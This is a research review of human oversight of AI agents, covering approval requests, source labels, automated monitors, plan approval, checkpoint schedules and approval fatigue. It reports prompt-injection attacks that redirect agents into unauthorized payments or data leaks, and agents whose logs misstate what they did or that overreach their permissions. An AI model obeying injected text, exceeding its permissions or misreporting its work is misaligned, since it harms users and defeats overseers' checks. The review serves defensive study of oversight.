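The monitor's accuracy also raises the question of whether a person needs to be consulted. It flagged or declined to clear 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 legitimate actions. Reviewers with the ledger refused 91 of 120 malicious proposals and 17 of 120 legitimate ones. The proposals differed, so the comparison is rough, but the monitor appears to be more accurate. When the researchers let it block actions directly, two small open models acting as the agents carried out unauthorized actions in 13 of 240 attacked runs, down from 110, and completed 206 of 240 legitimate jobs, down from 214.

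The researchers would ask the person only when the monitor reports incomplete evidence, and would tell them what is missing. This looks sensible if the monitor has a nearly complete record. When part of the record was missing and the monitor blocked every uncertain case, the agents finished only 76.7% of legitimate jobs. Many everyday tools may not provide a complete record, and users often don't state restrictions as precise as "summary totals only".

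### Source labels have no test with people

In theory, source labels are the most direct defense against prompt injection, because the evidence that an action was injected lies in what the agent read. As of early December 2026, however, no published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of people who see a request with a source label and people who see the same request without one.

Products don't provide the evidence either. Wang and colleagues found eight academic designs that label data, tools or agents by how far to trust them, but none of the 21 products they examined let users see or set such labels. In most of the academic designs, software uses the labels to block actions, and no reviewer reads them. Wang and colleagues argue that labeling effort alone doesn't explain why companies avoid the labels, because even the designs that require little labeling remain unused. They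 suspect that people naturally ask whether an action is risky but don't think of data as more or less trustworthy depending on where it came from. An experiment with labeled requests could test this hypothesis.

The closest study with human participants is *Options, Not Clicks*. Its interface labels data and keeps those labels attached as the agent works, so it can ask again when a new action goes beyond what the user has permitted. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred it to ordinary requests, and they felt surer about what they had permitted. But the researchers measured how people granted permission and rated the interfaces, not how many harmful actions they approved. The interface also differed from ordinary requests in other ways, including the choices it offered, so the labels may not be the reason for these results.

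*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a request card with a source label, for agents that operate a web browser. Just before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the real recipient, amount and destination from the page, and the card displays them outside the area that the page can alter. The card also labels the action as originating with the user or with the page. An outside recipient or an amount that doesn't appear in the user's instruction counts as coming from the page, and the card then marks the action as elevated risk. It does the same if the user's instruction didn't call for any submission, payment or similar step. The "deny" button is the default.

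Attacks succeeded in 68% to 100% of trials without the card, depending on the model behind the agent, and in none with it. However, the researchers replaced the human reviewer with a rule that denies every action marked as elevated risk. The 0% result therefore means that the software either marked each attack that reached a request as elevated risk or stopped it after approval. In one attack, the card showed the payee the user had named, and the page switched to the attacker's account after the rule approved the payment. The software detected the change and canceled the action. These findings about the software are useful, but people don't always heed a risk mark. In the HAT-Lab experiment, participants reported nothing unusual in three quarters of the attacks, even after an alert had interrupted them.

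The simulated trials also do not isolate the effect of the source label. In a version that the researchers describe as lacking provenance (information about origin), they removed the markers that identify page text for the agent's model. But the card apparently still checked where the recipient and amount came from.

The rule also has weaknesses that the test cases didn't expose. In the invoice case, the user had named the auditor and asked for something to be sent, so by the published rule the card would rate the email as low risk, because the label depends on who chose the recipient even though the harm depends on who chose the contents. The card may also rate a proper reply as elevated risk if a user writes "reply to my landlord" and the agent finds the address in the contacts, because the address doesn't appear in the instruction. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can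 fail when the user implies a recipient without naming one. They report no wrongly blocked tasks, but in their legitimate tasks the user supplied the recipient or amount, or the form was an ordinary one on the same site.

A fair experiment would need to include legitimate requests with values from web pages, contact lists and old emails, because finding such values is much of an agent's everyday work. Otherwise, participants could score perfectly by refusing every request with a value from outside. Including these requests would let researchers tell whether a source label raises d′ or only makes people refuse more.

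### Why simulated reviewers can't stand in for people

A second study of what approval requests should contain, *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), compared requests that the agent describes in its own words with a card built from the actual tool call. A hijacked agent can leave out or misstate the details that matter, so the card should make harmful actions easier to catch. The reviewers were simulated people and language models. The study has no data from human participants, and the researchers make no claim about how often people catch attacks.

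The simulated reviewers follow fixed rules. One compares everything on the card with what the task implies. A second looks only at the prominent details and misses differences at rates the researchers chose, such as 20% for a change in the part of an email address before the @ sign. A third believes whatever the agent writes.

The results depend on which rule the simulated reviewer follows. In 609 combinations of a task and an attack, a reviewer who compared everything let 54% of attacks through when reading the agent's description and 3% when reading the card. The reviewer who believed the agent let 54% through in both cases, because the card still included the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. When the researchers removed the box, the figure fell to 5%. The original card therefore either stops nearly all attacks or gives no more protection than the agent's description, depending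 on an assumption about human behavior that the simulation can't check. The result does suggest that designers could protect people who rely on the agent's explanation by leaving it out.

Testing language models avoids that circularity because they make their own decisions. Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 models from nine companies to judge 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models caught 30% of the harmful requests when reading the agent's description and 98% when reading the card. They refused none of the harmless requests when reading the description and 16% when reading the card. Most of those refusals occurred because the researchers had filled the messages with placeholder text, which the card displayed. The models gave this text as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals.

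These figures matter for products that already use a model to approve actions, but they don't predict what people would do. A model reads every field each time, while a person may skim the line that matters. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people with the ledger approved 7 of 40 local violations (17.5%), although the evidence was in the proposed action and its arguments. The models with the card missed 2% of the harmful requests, most of which were also recognizable from the call itself. The two sets of requests differed, so the gap can't be measured exactly, but it is in the expected direction. Models also don't tire, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early.

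Such tests can still screen designs cheaply. If 15 attentive models can't find a problem on the screen, people probably won't either, and the designer needs to add information. If the models do find it, the designer learns only that the screen contains enough evidence to identify it. How the agent's explanation affects people, for example, remains unknown. Removing it changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model, so the models evidently relied on the rest of the card. The card could be nearly as effective for people if they do the same, but it may not help them at all if they read the agent's friendly summary and click "allow".

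## Approving each step, approving a plan, or watching the agent work

An approval request appears just before a single action runs. The user with the supplier invoices could have stepped in earlier, by reading the agent's plan before it opened any files, or later, by watching it work or reviewing the finished work. The timing determines what evidence the user has and how much damage they can still prevent.

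### What a person can see at each point

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four forms of oversight: setting up controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing its work afterward. Controls set up in advance, such as the standing rules in Yan's simulated day, cover actions the agent has not yet proposed. Once a person has something specific to judge, they can decide at four points.

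| Point of decision | What the person can see | What they can still prevent | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Everything | Nothing looks wrong, because the agent hasn't opened the vendor's note yet |
| Before each action | The pending tool call, with as much history as the request shows | That action and later ones | Sending report.csv looks harmless unless the request reveals where the rows came from |
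| While watching | Each step as it happens | Whatever hasn't run yet | The copying of raw rows is visible for a moment |
| Afterward | The result and the record of the work | Further use of the result | The auditor already has the rows |

A plan written before the agent reads anything can't contain an injected action, so approving the plan helps against prompt injection only if a person or a program later checks the agent's actions against it. Approving a plan is more useful against overreach. For example, a traveler who sees an airport lounge pass they didn't ask for in the plan can remove it before the agent spends anything.

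*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a security framework for agents that operate a computer. In this framework, a plan preview shows the user the intended workflow before any consequential step, and the agent asks for confirmation before a step that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. The user can also pause the agent or take over to correct it when conditions change faster than the plan allowed for.

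People can still miss mistakes when an interface offers all of these at once. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for agents that use a web browser, lets people edit the plan, take over the browser, approve irreversible actions and check the final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used it for three web tasks at once. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong.

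Most of the errors were small. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. In another task, the agent's log showed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

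### Approving a plan

The clearest evidence for planning is that it helps prevent problematic actions. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed engaged. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but planning didn't improve people's success in stopping such actions to the same degree once they became visible.

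Planning may reduce problematic actions because it makes people state more clearly what they want. In Qu and colleagues' tests of Claude Code, instructions that spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch also reduced overreach. A user who corrects a plan adds similar instructions. If this explanation is right, a detailed request might work as well as a plan, and correcting the plan would matter more than approving it.

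The weaker result for stopping actions is harder to interpret because the strategies left people with different problems to catch. If planning removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to spot on average. Planners could then stop a smaller share of problematic actions than other users even if they were equally vigilant, so the finding doesn't show that planning makes people worse at intervening.

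An earlier, larger experiment found drawbacks in planning itself. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the researchers examined the effects of people taking part in the planning, the execution or both.

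Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, which improved the results. But in some tasks, people's changes made the plan worse. Taking part also required a lot of mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and didn't teach them when to trust the agent. Plausible plans misled people into trusting agents that were wrong, He and colleagues suggest.

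This is a serious limitation of plan approval, because a language model writes an orderly list of steps whether or not the steps will work. A reviewer can find the list sensible without noticing that it omits a necessary step or relies on a tool that will fail. The study appeared in spring 2025, so its agents were much weaker than today's. Current agents probably write fewer bad plans, but a reviewer who has seen many good ones may examine the next one less closely. The study also tested flawed plans, not hijacked agents, so it doesn't show how often people would approve a plan that served an attacker.

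### Watching the agent work

Someone who watches an agent can see problems that a plan could not have listed, such as a misleading web page. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using "dark patterns", page designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 websites modeled on popular shopping, social media and video services, each with one manipulative design.

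The researchers first ran six agents on the sites without human oversight. Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, was the most robust. It avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Then 22 people, who had not been told about dark patterns, each did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw Operator on eight. When overseeing, they watched a recording of Operator at work beside a text account of its actions. Letting the video run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

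| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator | Operator without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Choice that leads somewhere unexpected | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Repeated interruptions | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Emotional words or images | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Layout that favors one option | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
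| Exaggerated scarcity or popularity | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided |
| Misleading claims about what others did | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided |
| Needless steps, too many options, false urgency, shaming | 100.0% each | 100.0% each | Avoided |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
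| Optional registration presented as required | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |

Averaged over the 16 designs, participants avoided 72% of the manipulations when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. Tang and colleagues write that people did better with oversight in 14 of the 16 tasks, but by their figures people did better in ten, equally well in four and worse in two. Each percentage for a single task comes from only 10 to 12 people, so most of the differences on single tasks could be due to chance. The drop for forced registration, for instance, is from 4 of 10 people to 3 of 12.

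The last column complicates the claim that human oversight improved the results. The comparison measures how much an agent helps a person, whereas the usual argument for oversight is that a person helps the agent. On the 11 sites where Operator needed no help, the overseers avoided 98% of the manipulations, mostly by letting a good agent continue. On the five where Operator alone would have handed over the decision, the outcome depended on the person, and the overseers avoided 54%, compared with 33% by themselves. Tang and colleagues don't make clear how Operator's questions appeared in the recordings, so some participants may not have realized that the agent wanted an answer.

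The gain also came partly from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task counted as avoiding the manipulation, even if the participant hadn't noticed it. Every site contained a manipulation, so the study can't show how often the same people would have stopped the agent on a site without one.

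Overseeing the agent seems to have narrowed what people looked at, an effect Tang and colleagues call attentional tunneling. Four participants said they had focused only on the item the agent chose, and two inspected only the browser tab it opened. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags but later revisited the site and realized the bags might be too small. Another said of the agent's selection, "I did not even see other ones."

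The survey answers are weaker evidence of tunneling. Participants reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% when working alone. Even if all 176 answers in each condition were independent, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in six. Some of the gap could also be harmless, because a shopper who never looks at the other products can't fall for the false scarcity claims attached to them.

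The evidence on workload comes from the interviews. Eight participants described switching between the video and the text, and often missing actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Interpreting the agent left them less attention for the page.

Tang and colleagues' participants had nothing to do but watch. In the Magentic-UI study, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and do something else, mainly because it was slow. Few people are likely to watch as closely in everyday use as Tang and colleagues' participants did, and many will return to find the work finished.

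### Checking the record afterward

Reviewing finished work comes too late to stop actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. But it is often enough for research or code that nobody has used yet. The reviewer can also take their time and see the complete record.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested ways of presenting that record. In their second study, 12 people judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly, using one of three summaries. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy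 to approve, but the agent may have made a mistake in carrying out a single step.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that also highlighted evidence and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary interface (35 of 48 judgments correct) and 77.1% with the new one (37 of 48).

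| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface didn't help people catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people rejected fewer correct answers. They identified errors about 40 seconds faster, but the study had few participants and the 95% interval includes no difference, so the gain in speed is uncertain.

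The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), and their doubt was a useful sign that the answer needed another look. With the new interface, they were about equally confident either way (4.82 against 4.71). The tidier record seems to have removed the doubt without preventing the mistakes, though this comparison rests on only 11 missed errors under each interface.

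The checklist may have caused this. The researchers wrote it by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green check mark beside it. A summary based on the agent's account will repeat the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form. The consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' ledger were all correct, which may be why that interface did raise the catch rate.

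Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness among the 36 programmers whose coding agent sometimes produced silent defects. Dissanayake and colleagues had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Yet the programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%). Their confidence was nearly as high when they left a defect in place as when they fixed one. Seeing which of their first solutions had failed didn't make their confidence any more accurate in the second round.

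The programmers were better at judging how carefully they had worked. They rated their thoroughness at an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed a defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. They also spent about 11 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 6 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Asking users "How carefully did you check this?" might therefore be more informative than asking "Are you sure?"

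### How often to stop and check

If watching is tiring and a final check comes late, one compromise is to stop the agent a few times along the way. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled how often to do this. They first observed eight people using existing agents. Participants looked at the result and, if something was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

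The model calculates the time that a schedule of checks is expected to cost. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from i to the end is:

T(i, j) = c + P · V(j) + Σ Pₘ · [(m − i) · d + f + (j − m + 1) · r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time for a check, d the time to inspect one step while looking for the mistake, f the time to explain the correction, and r the time the agent needs to redo one step. P is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right, and Pₘ is the probability that the first mistake is at step m. The sum runs over every step from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the expected time for the rest of the task if the user follows the best schedule from step j onward. After finding a mistake at step m, the user knows that every earlier step is right, so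 the calculation resumes from m − 1. The full model lets these times and probabilities vary from step to step. A program can find the schedule with the lowest expected time by working backward from the last step.

A small example shows the tradeoff. Zhou and colleagues gave their simulated shopping agent eight steps, an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, and 20 seconds to redo a step. Suppose also that a check takes 10 seconds and inspecting one step takes 5. The time spent explaining a correction can be left out, as the researchers do when they calculate schedules, because someone has to correct every mistake no matter when it is found.

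Checking each step takes 10 seconds. One step in eight is wrong, which adds 5 seconds to inspect it, 20 seconds to redo it, and a new check of the redone step, which has the same chance of being wrong. If x is the expected added time per step in seconds, then x = 10 + 0.125 × (5 + 20 + x), which gives x = 15. Eight steps therefore add 120 seconds to the agent's normal working time.

With a single check at the end, the user spends only 10 seconds if all goes well. But a mistake in the first step spoils the other seven, so it costs 5 seconds to find and 160 seconds to redo everything. The same calculation for other fixed schedules gives these results:

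| When the user checks | Expected extra time |
|---|---|
| After every step | 120 s |
| After every second step | 94 s |
| After every fourth step | 101 s |
| Only at the end | 144 s |

Frequent checks waste the user's time and infrequent ones waste work, so the best schedule is in between. That schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. If each step had a 99% chance of being right, checking once at the end would take about 20 seconds, compared with about 26 for checking after every fourth step. Under the model, the best schedule has fewer checks as agents improve.

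Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people from a university, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. People checked more often, but each check was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to remember. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks.

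Intermediate checks saved time almost entirely when the agent made an early mistake. They cut task time by about 29% when the agent erred early and 2% when it erred in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it erred late. The experiment probably overstates the average saving, because six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, the agent would complete about a third of the tasks without a mistake, and an intermediate check on those tasks only adds time.

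The model's main assumption is that people recognize mistakes when they check. Even the eight people whose behavior inspired the model didn't always do so. In 5 of their 40 trials, they failed to identify a mistake, and in three of those they saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first bad step. If people recognize only half the mistakes at an intermediate check, the check takes just as long but saves roughly half as much work, so the best schedule would have fewer checks, or none until the end.

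The model also measures only time, so it is a poor guide to harmful actions. It assumes that the agent can redo any step, and its checks inspect steps that have already run. Some actions can't be undone, so an approval request has to come before them. Under the model, an agent that is right 99% of the time would seldom need to ask, even if the remaining 1% included sending a user's bank statements to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's accuracy.

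The two kinds of check could be combined, with time-based checks for the reversible parts of a task, such as filling a shopping cart, and an approval request before the payment. But participants didn't always judge well where they needed checks. They considered shopping trivial and thought it needed few, although the simulated agent made more mistakes per step in shopping than in the other two tasks.

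### Do people mainly fail to notice the moment that needs judgment?

Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' accounts that people needed a way to intervene and also needed to see that a risky moment called for their judgment. Most of the evidence on hidden faults fits this explanation, but it covers two different failures. People can fail to realize that they should look closely, or they can look closely at the wrong thing.

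The silent defects show the second failure clearly because the researchers recorded what the programmers did before handing over the code. The programmers went beyond the automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases, so they usually realized that some judgment was needed, but they still failed to fix 43 defects.

| What happened | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
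| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a canceled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero. Telling the others to be careful would have helped little, because they were already checking. They needed to know to test refunds. Knowing what to test was much harder in some tasks than in others. The programmers fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in another.

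Experiments that showed people when to check had similar results. HAT-Lab participants usually noticed nothing even after an alert interrupted them, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. The evidence was on the testers' screens, so they probably missed it because they weren't reading, not because they didn't know what to look for.

Some people notice a problem and continue anyway. One Magentic-UI user saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it. Another noticed that a list meant to have six recipes had only five and considered that good enough. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants saw that a site wanted them to register and accepted this as normal practice. Many people who approve overreach or a privacy leak have recognized the problem, as Zhang, Guo and Li's experiment with messages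 that leaked private information showed.

Recognition therefore seems to be the main difficulty when an agent makes a hidden mistake, but a smaller one when it does something the person might like. Even for hidden mistakes, better timing would probably fix only some of the failures. An experiment could separate the causes by telling one group only that the current step needs attention, telling another what evidence to look at, and giving a third group neither kind of help. Dissanayake and colleagues propose the second kind, such as software that points out which requirements the passing checks haven't covered. In the billing task, it would show the programmer that no test had included a refund. They haven't yet tested whether this would help.

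## Approval fatigue and attempts to ask less often

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Even a well-timed, informative request offers no protection if the reviewer has stopped reading requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It is also a common argument for asking reviewers less often. But reviewers can stop reading for other reasons, and most of the evidence is consistent with more than one explanation.

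### Four reasons to stop reading

Published accounts disagree about the cause of approval fatigue. The Singapore document describes users becoming used to requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, points to decision fatigue, in which repeated choices wear down judgment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes decision fatigue from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily, and from the gradual loss of reviewing skills.

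Three other causes can produce the same quick clicks as fatigue. One is habituation, in which people respond less to a stimulus each time it repeats, even when they are not tired. Another is trust, which can grow because the agent has been reliable. The third is a reasonable decision not to inspect requests when harmful ones are rare and the damage would be small.

A rough calculation shows when it is reasonable to approve requests without reading them. Suppose reading a request takes 20 seconds, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a careful reader stops half of the harmful ones. Reading one request then prevents, on average, 1/2,000 of the damage a harmful action would do, so it saves time only if that damage would take more than 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, to repair. A developer working in a disposable copy of a project can therefore reasonably skip the reading, but someone whose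 agent can reach a customer database can't, though neither knows the true rate of harmful requests.

An experimenter could tell the four explanations apart by planting the same harmful request at a random point among routine ones, then changing one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What makes scrutiny fall | What should restore it | Would it carry over to a new agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval fatigue | The number of recent requests | A break | Yes |
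| Habituation | Requests that look alike | A change in the request's appearance | Only if its requests look similar |
| Earned trust | A run of good results | A visible failure | Mostly not |
| Reasonable choice | Rare or minor harm, known from the start | News that the stakes or the risk have risen | Only if the risk is similar |

The decline over a session among Anthropic's 1,053 testers fits the first three rows equally well, but the remedies differ. Asking less often should help a tired reviewer but would do little for one who trusts the agent too much.

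### The same reviewers, months later

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same code reviewers over several months. It studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base, that AI agents submitted to public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The sample was the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and it included 11,429 reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

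The researchers also divided the reviews into tenths by how experienced the reviewer was at the time.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Among reviews that reached a verdict, approvals rose from 71% to 88%. The 6.7-point rise between halves is more reliable than the 14.5-point rise in the table because it compares each person's later reviews with their own earlier ones. If the researchers ranked all the reviews together, the last tenth would come only from the people who did the most reviews, and they may have differed from the others from the start.

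As approvals rose, comments fell, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues conclude that reflexive habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern better than well-founded trust alone, since a reviewer who had merely come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But the number of comments depends on the problems found as well as the reviewer's effort, so if the agents' code improved, an equally careful reviewer would comment less and approve more often. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge they had no direct measure of code quality.

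The rise in approval could instead reflect better pull requests, but the paper offers several arguments against this. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, though size is a poor guide to quality. In models fitted to each reviewer, the rise was associated with the number of reviews completed and not with the date. But a person's review count increases over time, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts (9 to 10 points), so an improvement in one agent is an unlikely cause. Several agents could still have improved at once, as language models generally did in 2025.

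In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' work rose from 30.7% to 41.7% by July. Tired reviewers would presumably have become more lenient with everyone, so this counts against fatigue in the strict sense. The main remaining explanations for the rise are habituation to agents' work, trust in agents and better code.

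The time measure is also inconclusive. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes waiting time. The reviewers may have had longer queues and read each item faster, or they may have read just as slowly. Their comments didn't become more perfunctory either, with the average length falling only from about 18 words to 17. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) likewise reports a change in reviewers' behavior but finds no decline in their language. Researchers could measure scrutiny directly by planting the same defects early and late in a reviewer's history.

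These people were also reviewing code rather than approving actions. They had a finished change to examine, could take hours, and could usually reverse a bad decision. Someone answering an approval request judges an action that hasn't happened yet, often in the middle of other work. Among the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, careful code reviewers approved actions without close review about as often as everyone else did, so how someone reviews code is a weak guide to how they approve actions.

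### What developers say about their own habits

Developers mention all four explanations when they describe approval requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The researchers suspect the first figure is too low because it is self-reported.

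Their 18 interviews suggest why. One developer said that nobody could go through all the requests. The same person also described something closer to habituation, because the agent kept "asking for similar permissions" and "after that, I stopped caring". Others had come to trust particular agents through experience, and 31.8% of those surveyed said they step back once an agent has proved reliable. Another interviewee approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. This isn't fatigue, because a deadline can make a reviewer careless from the first request, and halving the number of requests wouldn't remove the time pressure.

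Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews, conducted in July and August 2025, better support the view that limited oversight is a reasonable choice. Of the 17 experienced developers interviewed, 12 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers seldom watched agents in real time, partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. They used four shortcuts when reviewing the results: they took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for signs of trouble, and trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. Dhanorkar and Passi regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read.

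That defense works best for skimming small, testable changes and worst for deferring to the agent, because the developers deferred where they were least able to tell whether the agent deserved their trust. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and judged that the lines "looked legit".

Wu and colleagues' survey gives two more reasons to doubt that all the inattention is reasonable. First, developers who granted agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less review, but they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If they were skipping requests for good reasons, they might be expected to compensate, for example by restricting the agent's access. Second, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap persisted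 after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

Some of these developers may need each request less because they watch the agent's output instead. The Singapore document reports Anthropic usage data in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. The survey doesn't test this explanation. Wu and colleagues list the central claim about approval fatigue as a hypothesis for future work: scrutiny falls as the number of requests in a session grows.

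People who tire of requests can also switch to a bypass mode, which lets the agent run everything without asking. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 file-mishandling reports, and uninformative requests in 31. Users who turned on automatic approval had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

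### Oversight as a limited capacity

If a reviewer's attention can run out, each request about a harmless action leaves less attention for a later, dangerous one. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run at once and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold produces more requests.

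The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer has a capacity, C, and catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th request, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th on. A dangerous action can therefore get through either because the guard lets it run without asking or because the reviewer is too tired to notice it.

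Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. The formula gives these results for four invented guards:

| The guard asks about | Dangerous actions it asks about | Run without a request | Approved by the reviewer | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| The 30 it rates riskiest | 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
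| The 5 it rates riskiest | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 30 chosen at random | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7.0 |

Asking the reviewer about every action lets more dangerous ones through than asking about 30 well-chosen actions, because with 90 harmless requests in the mix, most of the dangerous ones come after the reviewer has stopped reading. But asking less often is safer only if the guard that chooses which actions to ask about can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. If it chooses at random, every cut in requests lets more dangerous actions through, since even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and an action that runs without a request can't be caught.

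Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to classify.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
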